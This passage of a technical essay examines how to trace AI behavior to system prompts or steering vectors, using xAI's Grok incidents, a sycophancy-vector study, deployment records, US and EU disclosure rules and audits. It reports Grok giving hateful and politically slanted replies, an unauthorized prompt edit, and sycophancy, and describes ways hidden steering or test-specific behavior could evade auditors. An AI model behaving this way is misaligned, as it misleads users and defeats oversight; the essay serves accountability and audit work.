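The explanation doesn't report any results from the ablations, such as the number of runs, the rate of hateful replies with and without each line, or whether any of the three lines was enough by itself. A copy of the full statement on a web page titled *groks instructies* lists eleven added lines. According to that copy, xAI deleted the whole set and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad responses, to confirm that it had solved the problem. If the simulations produced no bad responses, they are good evidence that the set as a whole caused the behavior. They don't separate the effect of the three named lines from that of the other eight, which include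 an instruction to be extremely skeptical and not to defer to mainstream authority or media. Eleven lines make only 2,048 combinations, so xAI could have tested every one on a few of the offending threads.

Outsiders had suspected a different line. Two days after the incident, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This was a reasonable guess because xAI had published the prompt containing that instruction, but the lines xAI later blamed were missing from the published prompts (Willison, 2025).

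The revised prompt quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also keeps the suspected instruction, still allowing politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. That makes it less likely that the instruction was sufficient on its own, but it could have acted together with the added lines, as A and B do above. xAI's statement doesn't address this.

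People also disagree about how much the model itself contributed. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But Elon Musk wrote in a 12 July post that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Willison quotes a similar objection from Ian Bicking, who thinks a small change to the system prompt could not push other models into racism or Nazism.

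Bicking's claim is probably too broad, but the objection is a good one. A deletion test uses only one model, so it can show that removing a line stops the behavior in that model, but not how much the behavior depended on the model's training. To measure that, xAI would have had to give the same eleven lines to a second model. If only Grok had produced hateful replies, the lines and the model would both have been necessary, and "independent of the underlying language model" would be misleading.

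### Changing a vector's strength and sign

A steering vector has no lines to delete, and none of its 4,096 numbers means much alone. To look for a responsible part, the company has to go back to the contrast pairs. It could leave out the 30 pairs with refund offers, recompute the vector, and compare refund rates under the old and new vectors. (The new vector may have a different length, so the company should adjust the strength before comparing them.)

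It is easier to establish whether a vector has an effect than whether a prompt does, because the company can change the vector's strength, $c$, and leave everything else alone. In a strength sweep, the model answers the same messages at several values of $c$, such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Chance is much less likely to produce a steady rise over five settings than a difference between two. Panickssery and colleagues' vector for accepting correction showed a steady rise over three settings. A prompt can't be tested this way because each line is either included or left out.

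The sweep needs the negative values. If the company tried only positive ones, a steady rise could come from general disruption, because a stronger push confuses the model more. Disruption should change the score in the same way when the company reverses the push, whereas the effect of the direction itself should change sign. For small strengths, the change in a behavior score $s$ is roughly

$$\Delta s(c) \approx a\,c + b\,c^2$$

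where $a$ is the effect of pushing along this particular direction and $b$ is an effect that is the same for either sign. Half the difference between $\Delta s(c)$ and $\Delta s(-c)$ gives $a\,c$, and half their sum gives $b\,c^2$. If the "warm" vector and its opposite both shorten replies by 30 words, the shortening has nothing to do with which way the vector points.

Even if a vector passes this check, many other directions might have the same effect, so researchers usually compare it with random vectors of the same length. The standard measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposites. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a steering vector and a random vector is typically only about 0.016 away from zero. Having a stronger effect than 100 random vectors is therefore a weak test, because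 those vectors are almost perpendicular to the steering vector.

### A stricter comparison on Qwen3-14B

In *SteerCheck*, published in August, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) introduced a stricter test and applied it to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They made the vector from contrast pairs in the usual way and added it at layer 28. On 128 two-answer questions, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The vector moved this gap by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction, enough to multiply the odds of the preferred answer by about 69.

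Equal length is a poor way to match directions, because the model may hardly react to one push and react strongly to another push of the same length. Luo and colleagues matched them on how much they changed the model's output on neutral text. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that the search for evil twins used. For the probabilities $p(t)$ of each next token without steering and $q(t)$ with it, the divergence is

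$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is about 0.10 if, for example, an even choice between two tokens becomes a 71–29 choice. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until the divergence on neutral text was between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the sycophancy questions to set the strength, so they could not tune a direction to do well on them.

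They then compared the vector with 960 others, 320 of each of three kinds. Isotropic directions are completely random. PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. Sign-randomized directions come from the vector's own contrast pairs. For each pair's difference $d_i$, Luo and colleagues in effect tossed a coin, reversed the difference on tails, and averaged the results:

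$$v_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

The idea was to keep the texts, the model and the construction method the same while scrambling which half of each pair was labeled sycophantic.

| Comparison directions | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Directions that beat the vector's 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
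|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 25.3% |

The researchers preregistered the criterion that the vector had to beat each kind of direction with a p-value below 0.01, after adjusting for three comparisons. Four of the 320 sign-randomized directions did better than the vector, which gives $(4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.01558$, so the vector failed against them. It failed very narrowly, since by the same arithmetic it would have passed if only two had done better.

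The last column of the table suggests why this comparison was so hard to win. If all 200 contrast pairs had exactly the same difference $d$, then 108 heads and 92 tails would give an average of $\frac{108 - 92}{200}\,d = 0.08\,d$. Matching on divergence scales this very short vector up until it affects neutral text as much as the real one does. Here that takes a factor of 12.5, which gives the real vector again. With more tails than heads, the result would be the real vector with its sign reversed.

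Real pairs differ from each other, so the resemblance is only partial. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is about

$$A = \frac{\text{typical size of } d_i \text{ along the average direction}}{\text{typical total length of } d_i}$$

where "typical" means the root mean square over all the pairs. For this vector $A$ was 0.606, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.577. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the part along the average direction and the total length of the scrambled vector shrink at the same rate. One uncomfortable consequence is that clean, consistent pairs, which are what one wants for making a good vector, also produce the closest look-alikes.

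All four sign-randomized directions that beat the vector closely resembled it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The experiment could not tell the vector apart from such similar directions, so the failure isn't evidence that the vector's effect had nothing to do with sycophancy. Luo and colleagues worked this out only after they had the results, and they rightly left the failed verdict in place. They also note that the resemblance does not invalidate the p-value.

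The vector's advantage over random directions also looks less impressive because directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect. Isotropic directions raised the sycophancy score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the vector's effect. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so their effects on sycophancy should roughly cancel. The positive average suggests that disturbing the model at all tends to raise the score. But direction clearly matters too, because the reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90.

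The second part of the preregistered test covered the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 score changes was −1.50, clearly in the wrong direction, and the vector failed this part against all three kinds of comparison. It would therefore have failed the test overall even without the four look-alikes. However, Luo and colleagues had not established how often a good vector would pass this part, so the failure is hard to interpret.

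### Vectors that passed the test

To check whether any vectors could pass this kind of test, Luo and colleagues later ran it on four other combinations of model and behavior, with 512 questions and 999 comparison directions of each kind. Vectors for continuing an English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors against toxic language passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These passes are weaker evidence about the anti-sycophancy result than they seem. For the new tests, the researchers balanced the coin tosses so that every block of 16 pairs had exactly eight reversed. In the example with 200 identical pairs, balanced tosses would cancel $d$ completely and leave no look-alikes. The passes show that a vector can meet criteria like these, but not that one could have met them against the original sign-randomized directions.

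The three passes are also fragile. The sign-randomized comparison assumes that, if the labels meant nothing, the two halves of each pair would be equally likely to come in either order. All three results failed when the researchers allowed for a small departure from this assumption, with a sensitivity setting of 1.10. That setting usually means odds of 1.1 to 1, or about 52–48 instead of 50–50.

### Did the intended concept do the work?

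A vector that outperforms other directions still may not work through the concept in its label. In the pairs used to build the anti-sycophancy vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic answer with "Yes", so their average could easily contain a general tendency to disagree.

Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. A vector that makes the model stick to the facts should raise the score of the correct answer when the user is wrong and not lower it when the user is right. With two scoring methods for each model, the vector raised the correct answer's score in all four cases when the user was wrong. But it lowered the score in three of the four when the user was right, which looks more like contradicting people than correcting them.

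The exception was Qwen3-14B, scored on its choice between complete answers. Even there, steering did not produce more correct choices. With mistaken users, the model chose correctly on 51 of the 64 facts before steering and 50 after. The score for mistaken users rose in all four cases, so reporting only that score would have made all four look like successes.

When human raters read free-form replies, the results for the two models were nearly reversed. With steering, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and it passed the preset check for harm to users who were right. Qwen3-14B improved by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance. Whether steering helped therefore depended on the model and on how the researchers measured the behavior, and 64 facts are too few to settle the question.

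The company could build a similar check for "warm but brief" by writing messages that each ask three questions. A model that has become brief should answer all three in few words, whereas one that stops early will leave the last unanswered. The check works equally well for a vector and for a line in a prompt.

A prompt also allows a check that has no exact counterpart for vectors. The company can replace a line with a paraphrase, and then with an unrelated line of the same length. If the line's meaning causes the behavior, the paraphrase should keep most of the effect and the unrelated line should lose it. Batorski and colleagues found fluent but irrelevant prompts, so the company shouldn't assume this result without testing.

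### A system with both a prompt and a vector

An operator may use a prompt and a steering vector together, or write a prompt for a model to which its host adds a vector. To trace a behavior in such a system, someone has to test all four combinations. Suppose the refund rates are:

| | Vector off | Vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt off | 2% | 6% |
| Prompt on | 10% | 30% |

Write $Y_{pv}$ for the rate, with $p$ and $v$ equal to 1 when the prompt and the vector are on. The interaction is

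$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

which here is $30 - 10 - 6 + 2 = 16$ percentage points. Alone, the prompt adds 8 points and the vector adds 4, but together they add 28. Most of the refund promises appear only when both are on. A negative interaction would mean that the two overlap, as when either is enough to make nearly every reply brief and adding the other changes little.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, the prompt alone adds 1.69 and the vector alone adds 1.14. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 26%. The actual rate is 30%, which leaves an interaction of 0.21. With 1,000 replies in each of the four settings, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.29, so the interaction could well be zero. On the percentage scale, the interaction is 16 points with a standard error of about 2 points, so it is clearly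 above zero.

Both results are correct. The company pays for each refund, so it should estimate the damage in percentage points. Someone trying to understand the model would learn more from the log-odds, which suggest that the prompt and the vector push in the same direction without either changing how the other works. In the nearest published example, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the effects of two sentences in a text about Antarctica also roughly added up on the log-odds scale, though that example didn't involve a vector.

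Responsibility is hard to divide when the prompt and the vector interact. Removing the prompt from the full system prevents 24 points of refund promises and removing the vector prevents 20, but removing both prevents only 28. One convention for dividing the total, the Shapley value, averages what each artifact adds when it is introduced first and when it is introduced second. It gives the prompt $(8 + 24)/2 = 16$ points and the vector $(4 + 20)/2 = 12$, which add up to 28. Weighting the two orders equally is a choice, and a contract between the operator and the host could reasonably choose another method.

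The test also has to hold the vector's strength fixed, since the interaction may be quite different at $c = 2$ than at $c = 1$. Whoever runs the test must be able to switch off both the prompt and the vector. If the host adds a vector without telling the operator, the operator can run only the two settings in which the vector is on. It would find that its prompt adds 24 points, but it could not tell that the same prompt would add only 8 on the unsteered model.

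## Recording what was deployed

If a host adds a steering vector without telling the operator, the operator's records are incomplete, as are its tests. If a customer disputes the refund promise in the lamp reply six months later, the company may be unable to reproduce the system that wrote the reply, even with its prompt on file.

A record is complete if a competent outsider with access to the same model could rebuild the behavior from it without asking the company anything. Because the model samples its words, the rebuilt system only has to produce the same kinds of replies at about the same rates. The company can store test messages and their results so that others can check this. If a manager judged 75 of 100 replies acceptable, a faithful copy should usually score within about 12 points of that on another 100 replies. A score of 50 would suggest that the record is missing something important.

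### The record for a prompt

Suppose the company that rents a closed model deploys a prompt from the 30-round GEPA search described earlier. Its record could look like this, with invented settings and scores:

| Field | House-style prompt |
|---|---|
| Exact text | All 3,000 characters, including line breaks |
| Template and role | System message, followed by the customer's email as the user message |
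| Model version | The provider's dated version name, with the dates of use |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens |
| Optimizer | GEPA, with its code version, random seed and budget, and the model that wrote the revisions |
| Data | The 200 pairs, marked as 100 for feedback and 100 for selection |
| Score | The judging model's version and instructions; 60 for the seed prompt, 75 for the final one |
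| Rejected candidates | 20 revisions that failed on their small batch and nine accepted prompts that lost to the winner, with scores |

To run the prompt, the stranger needs the text, the template, the model version and the decoding settings. The decoding settings are easy to forget because they aren't part of the prompt. Temperature, for example, is a number $T$ that divides every token's score before the softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher one with probability

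$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/T}}$$

which is 73% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 0.5$. A stranger who guessed the temperature could get noticeably different replies from the same prompt.

Recording the optimizer, data and score helps anyone who wants to repeat the search on another model. The rejected candidates help an auditor judge the company's choice. One of them might have scored 74 without promising a refund, and the auditor could not learn that from the winning prompt's text.

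The model version is the weakest field in the record. For a rented model, the record contains only a name, and only the provider holds the model itself. Once the provider retires the model, even a perfect record can't be used for reruns.

### The record for a vector

A company that hosts its own open-weight model can avoid that problem by keeping the weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. It can identify them with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if anything in the file changes. Its record for a steering vector could look like this, again with invented settings:

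| Field | House-style vector |
|---|---|
| Values | 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, with a hash of the file |
| Layer | The output of layer 16, counting the first layer as 1 |
| Token positions | Every position, including the prompt and the customer's email |
| Strength | $c = 4$ |
| Normalization | None: the raw average, of length 6, with no rescaling of the activations afterwards |
| Trigger condition | None: on for every request |
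| Model hash | Hashes of the weights and the tokenizer, plus the number format used in serving |
| Contrast pairs | Both halves of all 200 pairs, with the settings that produced the unmodified model's replies |
| Settings tried | Every layer and strength tested, with scores |
| Prompt and decoding | The plain seed prompt, temperature 0.7, at most 400 tokens |

The last row is there because a steered model still receives a prompt and samples its words, so the record for a vector has to include most of what the record for a prompt includes.

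Small omissions from the record can substantially change the behavior someone reproduces from it. With the raw vector of length 6, a strength of 4 moves the activations by a distance of 24. Someone who assumed that the company had first scaled the vector to length 1 would move them by only 4, and might conclude that the vector barely works. Layer numbers can also be misread because some software counts layers from 0 and some from 1.

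The serving software's configuration file may not be enough either, because it records only the defaults, and in IBM's vLLM plug-in a single request can override them.

The company needs the contrast pairs only to recompute the vector for a new model. The pairs include customers' emails, as does the data for the prompt search, so the company may have to delete some pairs for privacy reasons. If it does, it should note which ones, since a vector recomputed from the remaining pairs would be slightly different.

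### What ordinary request logs capture

A request to a text API normally contains the model name, the system message, the customer's message and the decoding settings. If the company logs whole requests, it saves the house-style prompt each time without a separate record-keeping step. The logs also capture temporary versions of the prompt that were never added to the official file.

Some software, however, logs only the name of a template and fills in the text later. A provider may also put its own text before the operator's, and the operator's log would not contain that text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of safety practices at nine AI companies, notes that xAI's published prompts include prefixes the company injects into requests to Grok models through its API.

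When a vector is set in the server's configuration, the company's software sends the same request at $c = 0$ as at $c = 4$. The replies differ, but two replies to the same message differ anyway because of sampling. An investigator who has only logs of the requests and replies can't tell whether a vector was on or which one it was.

A request log can capture a steering vector if the client sends the vector with the request. Goodfire's customers sent their feature edits in an extra field, so a log of the full request would have included them, but a log of only the messages would not. The same is true of a soft prompt that the client sends as embeddings. If the host stores the soft prompt and the client sends only its name, the log contains only the name.

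A server can fix this gap with little extra storage. Saving the full vector with each of a million requests would take about 8.2 gigabytes. The server could instead save the vector once and add its 32-byte hash to each log entry, along with the layer, positions and strength. This would take roughly 100 bytes per request, or 0.1 gigabytes for a million requests. The server should log the values it actually used, since values copied from a configuration file would miss any overrides.

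A text prompt leaves a better record by default, but a company that controls its server can log a steering vector just as reliably. It can't if the host controls the server and doesn't disclose the vector.

### Folding a vector into a bias

Logging the vector assumes that it exists as a separate file. But for the simplest kind of steering, someone can remove that file without changing the model's behavior.

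The last step in a transformer layer multiplies an intermediate vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, called the bias. The model then adds the result to the residual stream. If the software adds the same steering vector at every position after this step, the result is

$$Wx + b + c\,v = Wx + (b + c\,v)$$

The right side is an ordinary layer with the bias $b + c\,v$. A company can therefore save a new checkpoint (a copy of the weights) with this bias and delete the vector. Apart from rounding, the new checkpoint gives the same outputs as the old one with steering. It needs no plug-in, and the strength and layer no longer appear as settings.

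Many open-weight models, including the Llama family, have no bias at this point in the network. The company would have to add one, which visibly changes the structure of the file, and make sure its serving software reads it. If the model already has a bias, the structure stays the same and 4,096 of perhaps 8 billion numbers change, about one in two million.

The edited checkpoint's hash will differ from the original's, but the hashes can't show what changed. With both checkpoints, an investigator can subtract the old bias from the new one to recover $c\,v$. This doesn't separate the strength $c$ from the vector $v$, since $c = 4$ with $v$ gives the same result as $c = 1$ with $4v$, but only the product affects the model. Without the original checkpoint, the investigator can't tell from the biases that anyone edited them. A complete record of a folded vector therefore needs the hashes of both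 checkpoints as well as the vector's own record.

Folding into a bias fails when the push isn't constant. If $m_t$ is 1 at the token positions where the software applies the vector and 0 elsewhere, the steered activation is

$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,c\,v$$

and no single bias can be $c\,v$ at some positions and zero at others. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the prompt, for example, so folding one of them into a bias would also change how the model processes the prompt. Folding also fails if the software rescales the activation to its old length after adding the vector, because the size of the correction then depends on the activation. The same is true of activation capping. A host that steers for one customer but not another can't use a shared checkpoint with a changed bias for both.

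A trigger condition also rules out a plain bias, but the weights can still hold something close to conditional steering, as with the input-dependent weight edit described earlier. Suppose the vector should switch on when a measurement $s \cdot u$ of the layer's input $u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Someone could add a unit to the layer's internal network that contributes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s \cdot u - \tau)\,v$$

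This is zero below the threshold and pushes along $v$ above it, although the push grows with the excess and doesn't stay at a fixed strength. (Many models use a smoother function than ReLU, which would blur the threshold.)

The company has no equally exact way to move a text prompt's effect into the weights, because the prompt's tokens affect the reply through the attention mechanism, by an amount that depends on the message. The company would normally have to train the model to imitate its own prompted replies, which would only approximate the effect.

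### The unauthorized Grok prompt of May 2025

Records of approved changes don't help if someone can make a change without approval. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation in full. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, circumventing the company's code review process for prompts. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

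xAI told the public that it had reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised extra checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could review each change.

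xAI's statement didn't include the text of the unauthorized edit. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no technical detail about what changed or how the edit got through. Outsiders had only the replies and the company's summary, far less than they would need to reproduce the behavior.

If xAI logged the full requests to its model, it would have had a record of the edited prompt even though the reviewers never saw it. If the same person had instead changed a steering vector's strength on the server, ordinary request logs would not have recorded the change.

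### What publishing a prompt proves

Publication proves that a company released a particular text by a certain date. If the site keeps old versions, outsiders can also compare them line by line. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions when people asked the model for its own. xAI changed the prompt and published the change, so Willison (2025) could identify the most relevant new line, which told the model to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

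It doesn't prove that the text is complete or current, as the lines missing from Grok's published prompts in July 2025 showed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. That would help with unauthorized edits too, provided that they go through the same deployment system. When publishing is a separate manual step, a person who bypasses review has no reason to carry it out. (Whether the published text is what the servers run is a matter for outside verification.)

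xAI's repository is still public but seems to be out of date. On 23 September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update. The Future of Life Institute puts it in December 2025. By either date, the last update came before Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 12 August, and before the flagship model that the company had released a month earlier. The company may have kept the same prompts for all that time, but it seems more likely that it changed them without publishing the changes.

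Anthropic still publishes prompts for its Claude apps, with important gaps. According to its *System prompts*, it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use versions that it doesn't publish. The published updates also don't apply to the API. Claude Code's prompt isn't included either, so outsiders couldn't use these pages to look up the April 2026 line that limited the length of its responses.

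An incomplete record can mislead someone who compares versions. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt said the model could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, and the newer one didn't mention this. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the feature. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described rules for ending conversations and said they came from a separate block of instructions added after the core prompt. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, though this one fits Anthropic's statement that it leaves some versions unpublished.

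Even so, Anthropic publishes more than most of its competitors. As of 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about system prompts for deployed models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or the three Chinese companies it covered.

### What M-26-04 lets federal agencies ask for

A large customer can demand documentation that a company doesn't publish. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is Memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It tells federal agencies that buy large language models to put requirements for truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts, and to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies. The memo does not apply to national security systems.

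The memo has two tiers of disclosure, one required and one optional. Agencies must always request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to send feedback. If an agency decides that it needs more, it can also ask about system-level prompts that give the model "natural language instructions" on how to answer. The memo recommends that, "where practicable", agencies avoid requirements that force a vendor to disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights".

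Whether the memo's wording covers a steering vector depends on who adds it. Suppose the house-style company sells its email assistant to an agency. Since the company didn't develop the model, the enhanced tier covers "additional controls to modify an LLMs output" that the company applies. The examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters. A steering vector should count too, though it isn't listed, because it clearly modifies the output and the list gives only examples. So should a vector folded into a bias, which is close to fine-tuning.

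If the developer adds the vector to its own model and sells the model directly, the wording fits less well. The passage on third parties doesn't apply, and a vector isn't a natural language instruction. A vector meant to make answers more factual might fall under another item, on actions that affect the factuality of outputs, but that item is listed under training activities. A vector for warmth would fit none of the listed items. The agency could still ask about such vectors, because it can request other information directly relevant to the two principles.

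Even where the wording applies, the vendor might comply by disclosing only that it "adjusts tone with activation steering", because the memo doesn't specifically require the layer, the strength or the vector's values. A vendor could also argue that 4,096 numbers from inside the model are sensitive technical data. That would be a weak argument for the numbers alone, since they reveal very little about the model's weights, but the memo leaves the question open.

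The memo also contains little about keeping records over time. A footnote suggests that agencies consider requiring vendors to update their disclosures when they add features or components, which could include a new steering vector. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

M-26-04 appears to be still in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy applied it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. The letter requires contractors to maintain audit logs and disclose material model updates, and calls for "insight into third-party alterations"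 in riskier deployments. Its guidance doesn't list what the audit logs must contain, so a contractor could log every message and reply but leave out a steering vector added on the server.

The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has proposed its own contract clause on language models and asked for comments on it. On 3 August, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, and three other groups urged the agency to remove the "unbiased AI principles" from its revised draft.

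### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, whoever their customers are, to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. The documentation includes the model's architecture, training and evaluation results. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it also covers adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A permanent steering vector might count as an adaptation, but the Act doesn't mention steering.

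The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific about prompts. It isn't legally binding, but developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories must include in their Model Report a specification of how they intend the model to operate, "including by [...] providing the system prompt". This goes further than M-26-04, where an agency has to decide to ask. Developers send the report to the EU's AI Office, so they can comply without publishing their prompts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this measure, and Meta declined to sign.

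Measure 7.1 doesn't mention steering vectors. A developer that uses one to make its model more cautious would have to describe caution as an intended behavior, but could probably leave out the vector's values, layer and strength. The AI Office would then have the exact text of the prompt but only a description of what the vector is for.

The house-style company is an operator, not the model's developer, so neither the Act's documentation duty nor Measure 7.1 would normally require it to hand over its own prompt or vector. M-26-04 would apply to the company more directly if it sold to a federal agency.

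The code's rules for serious incidents would also be hard to follow without a record of the vector. Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and include the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. They must keep the related documentation for at least five years. If a developer changed a vector's strength in March and discovered the harm in September, it would need to know the vector's strength when the model wrote each harmful reply.

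## What an outside auditor can verify

All the records described so far come from the company that is accountable for them. An outside auditor wants to know whether those records match the system that replies to customers.

Suppose a consumer agency hires an auditor after several customers complain that the house-style company promised them refunds and never paid. The company might only let the auditor write to its email assistant. It might also hand over its prompt or vector, supply a copy of the base model, or let the auditor inspect its servers.

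### Writing to the live service

The auditor can send the assistant 300 complaints and count the replies that promise a refund. If none do, the true rate for complaints like these is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no promises in 300 replies only about 5% of the time. The test works the same way whether the company uses a prompt or a vector, since the replies come from the complete system.

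*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as a strength of black-box audits that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That seems too strong, because a server that can apply a steering vector to one customer's requests and not another's can also leave it off for the auditor's. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's behavior on them without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor should therefore send test prompts from ordinary customer accounts.

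An auditor who can only exchange text with an assistant can learn little about what causes its behavior. A warm, brief reply could come from a prompt, a steering vector or retraining. The auditor can ask the assistant for its instructions, but the answer is weak evidence about the prompt, and a steering vector has no text for the model to repeat.

### Testing a disclosed prompt or vector

If the company rents a closed model and discloses its prompt, the auditor can often rebuild the assistant. The auditor sends the prompt and the test emails to the same model through the provider's API, then compares the replies with those of the live service. Suppose the live service promises a refund in 30% of 1,000 replies, and the rebuilt assistant does so in 10% of 1,000. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance can't explain it. The company may have left out a line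 of the prompt, named the wrong model version or failed to mention a vector, but the auditor can't tell which from the comparison.

Equal rates would support the disclosure without proving it. For example, if the disclosure left out a line about injuries, the omission would not affect the rates if none of the test emails mentioned an injury.

A disclosed steering vector is harder to test than a disclosed prompt. The auditor can read the contrast pairs, but needs a model to add the vector to. The auditor can download the company's model if its weights are open. With only a text API to a closed model, the auditor can't test the company's description of the vector.

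### A copy of the base model

With a copy of the base model, the auditor can add the disclosed vector at the recorded layer, vary its strength and measure the results. But the auditor can't tell from the copy what the company's servers do. If the company supplies the model without disclosing its vector, the auditor could end up studying a model that no customer uses, and the company could still truthfully say that it gave white-box access to its model.

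The same thing can happen with an undisclosed prompt, but the auditor can at least try likely prompts on the copy. Trying enough prompts might also cover an undisclosed vector, if one of them puts the model into the same state as the vector does.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is countable, meaning they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation, which is a point in a space of, say, 4,096 dimensions. Prompts can therefore reach only countably many points, which together take up no volume. Similarly, if someone moves the number 7 along a line by a random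 real distance, the probability of landing on another whole number is zero.

A real steering vector isn't random, because it comes from the same model that it steers. The proof handles this by treating everything as a function of the weights $\Theta$. Let $\tilde r(\Theta)$ be the steered activation for one message, and let $r'(\Theta)$ be the unsteered activation for some other prompt. Define

$$g(\Theta) = \|r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta)\|^2$$

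The function $g$ is zero exactly when the other prompt reproduces the steered activation. It is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so it is enough to find one choice of weights for which $g$ is not zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for every case. For randomly drawn weights, the probability that any particular prompt matches is therefore zero. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

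The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU. (ReLU has a corner at zero, so it isn't real-analytic.)
- The weights started from an ordinary random draw and went through a finite number of training steps.
- The vector is a difference between two averages, each over at least two prompts. The prompts vary in length, and no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side.

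Mishra and colleagues say that all practical contrast sets meet the conditions on the prompts. The condition on tokens seems too strict if read literally, since many chat models use the same marker at the start of every prompt. But a weaker condition appears to be enough for the proof, so the result probably still holds.

Someone could also choose a vector so that the steered activation equals another prompt's activation at one position. Even then, the two activations almost surely differ at the next token. The theorem does not apply to soft prompts, because their vectors can take any values, so there are uncountably many possible soft prompts.

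The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model with a persona vector (a direction for a character trait, here malice) and gave it ten questions, including one about how to get ahead quickly in a career. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to try to recover the text from the activations. SipIt runs every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

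SipIt recovered the questions from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and question. The researchers then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. In most cases, these tokens formed the original question, which the model answered in its usual way, with advice such as setting clear goals.

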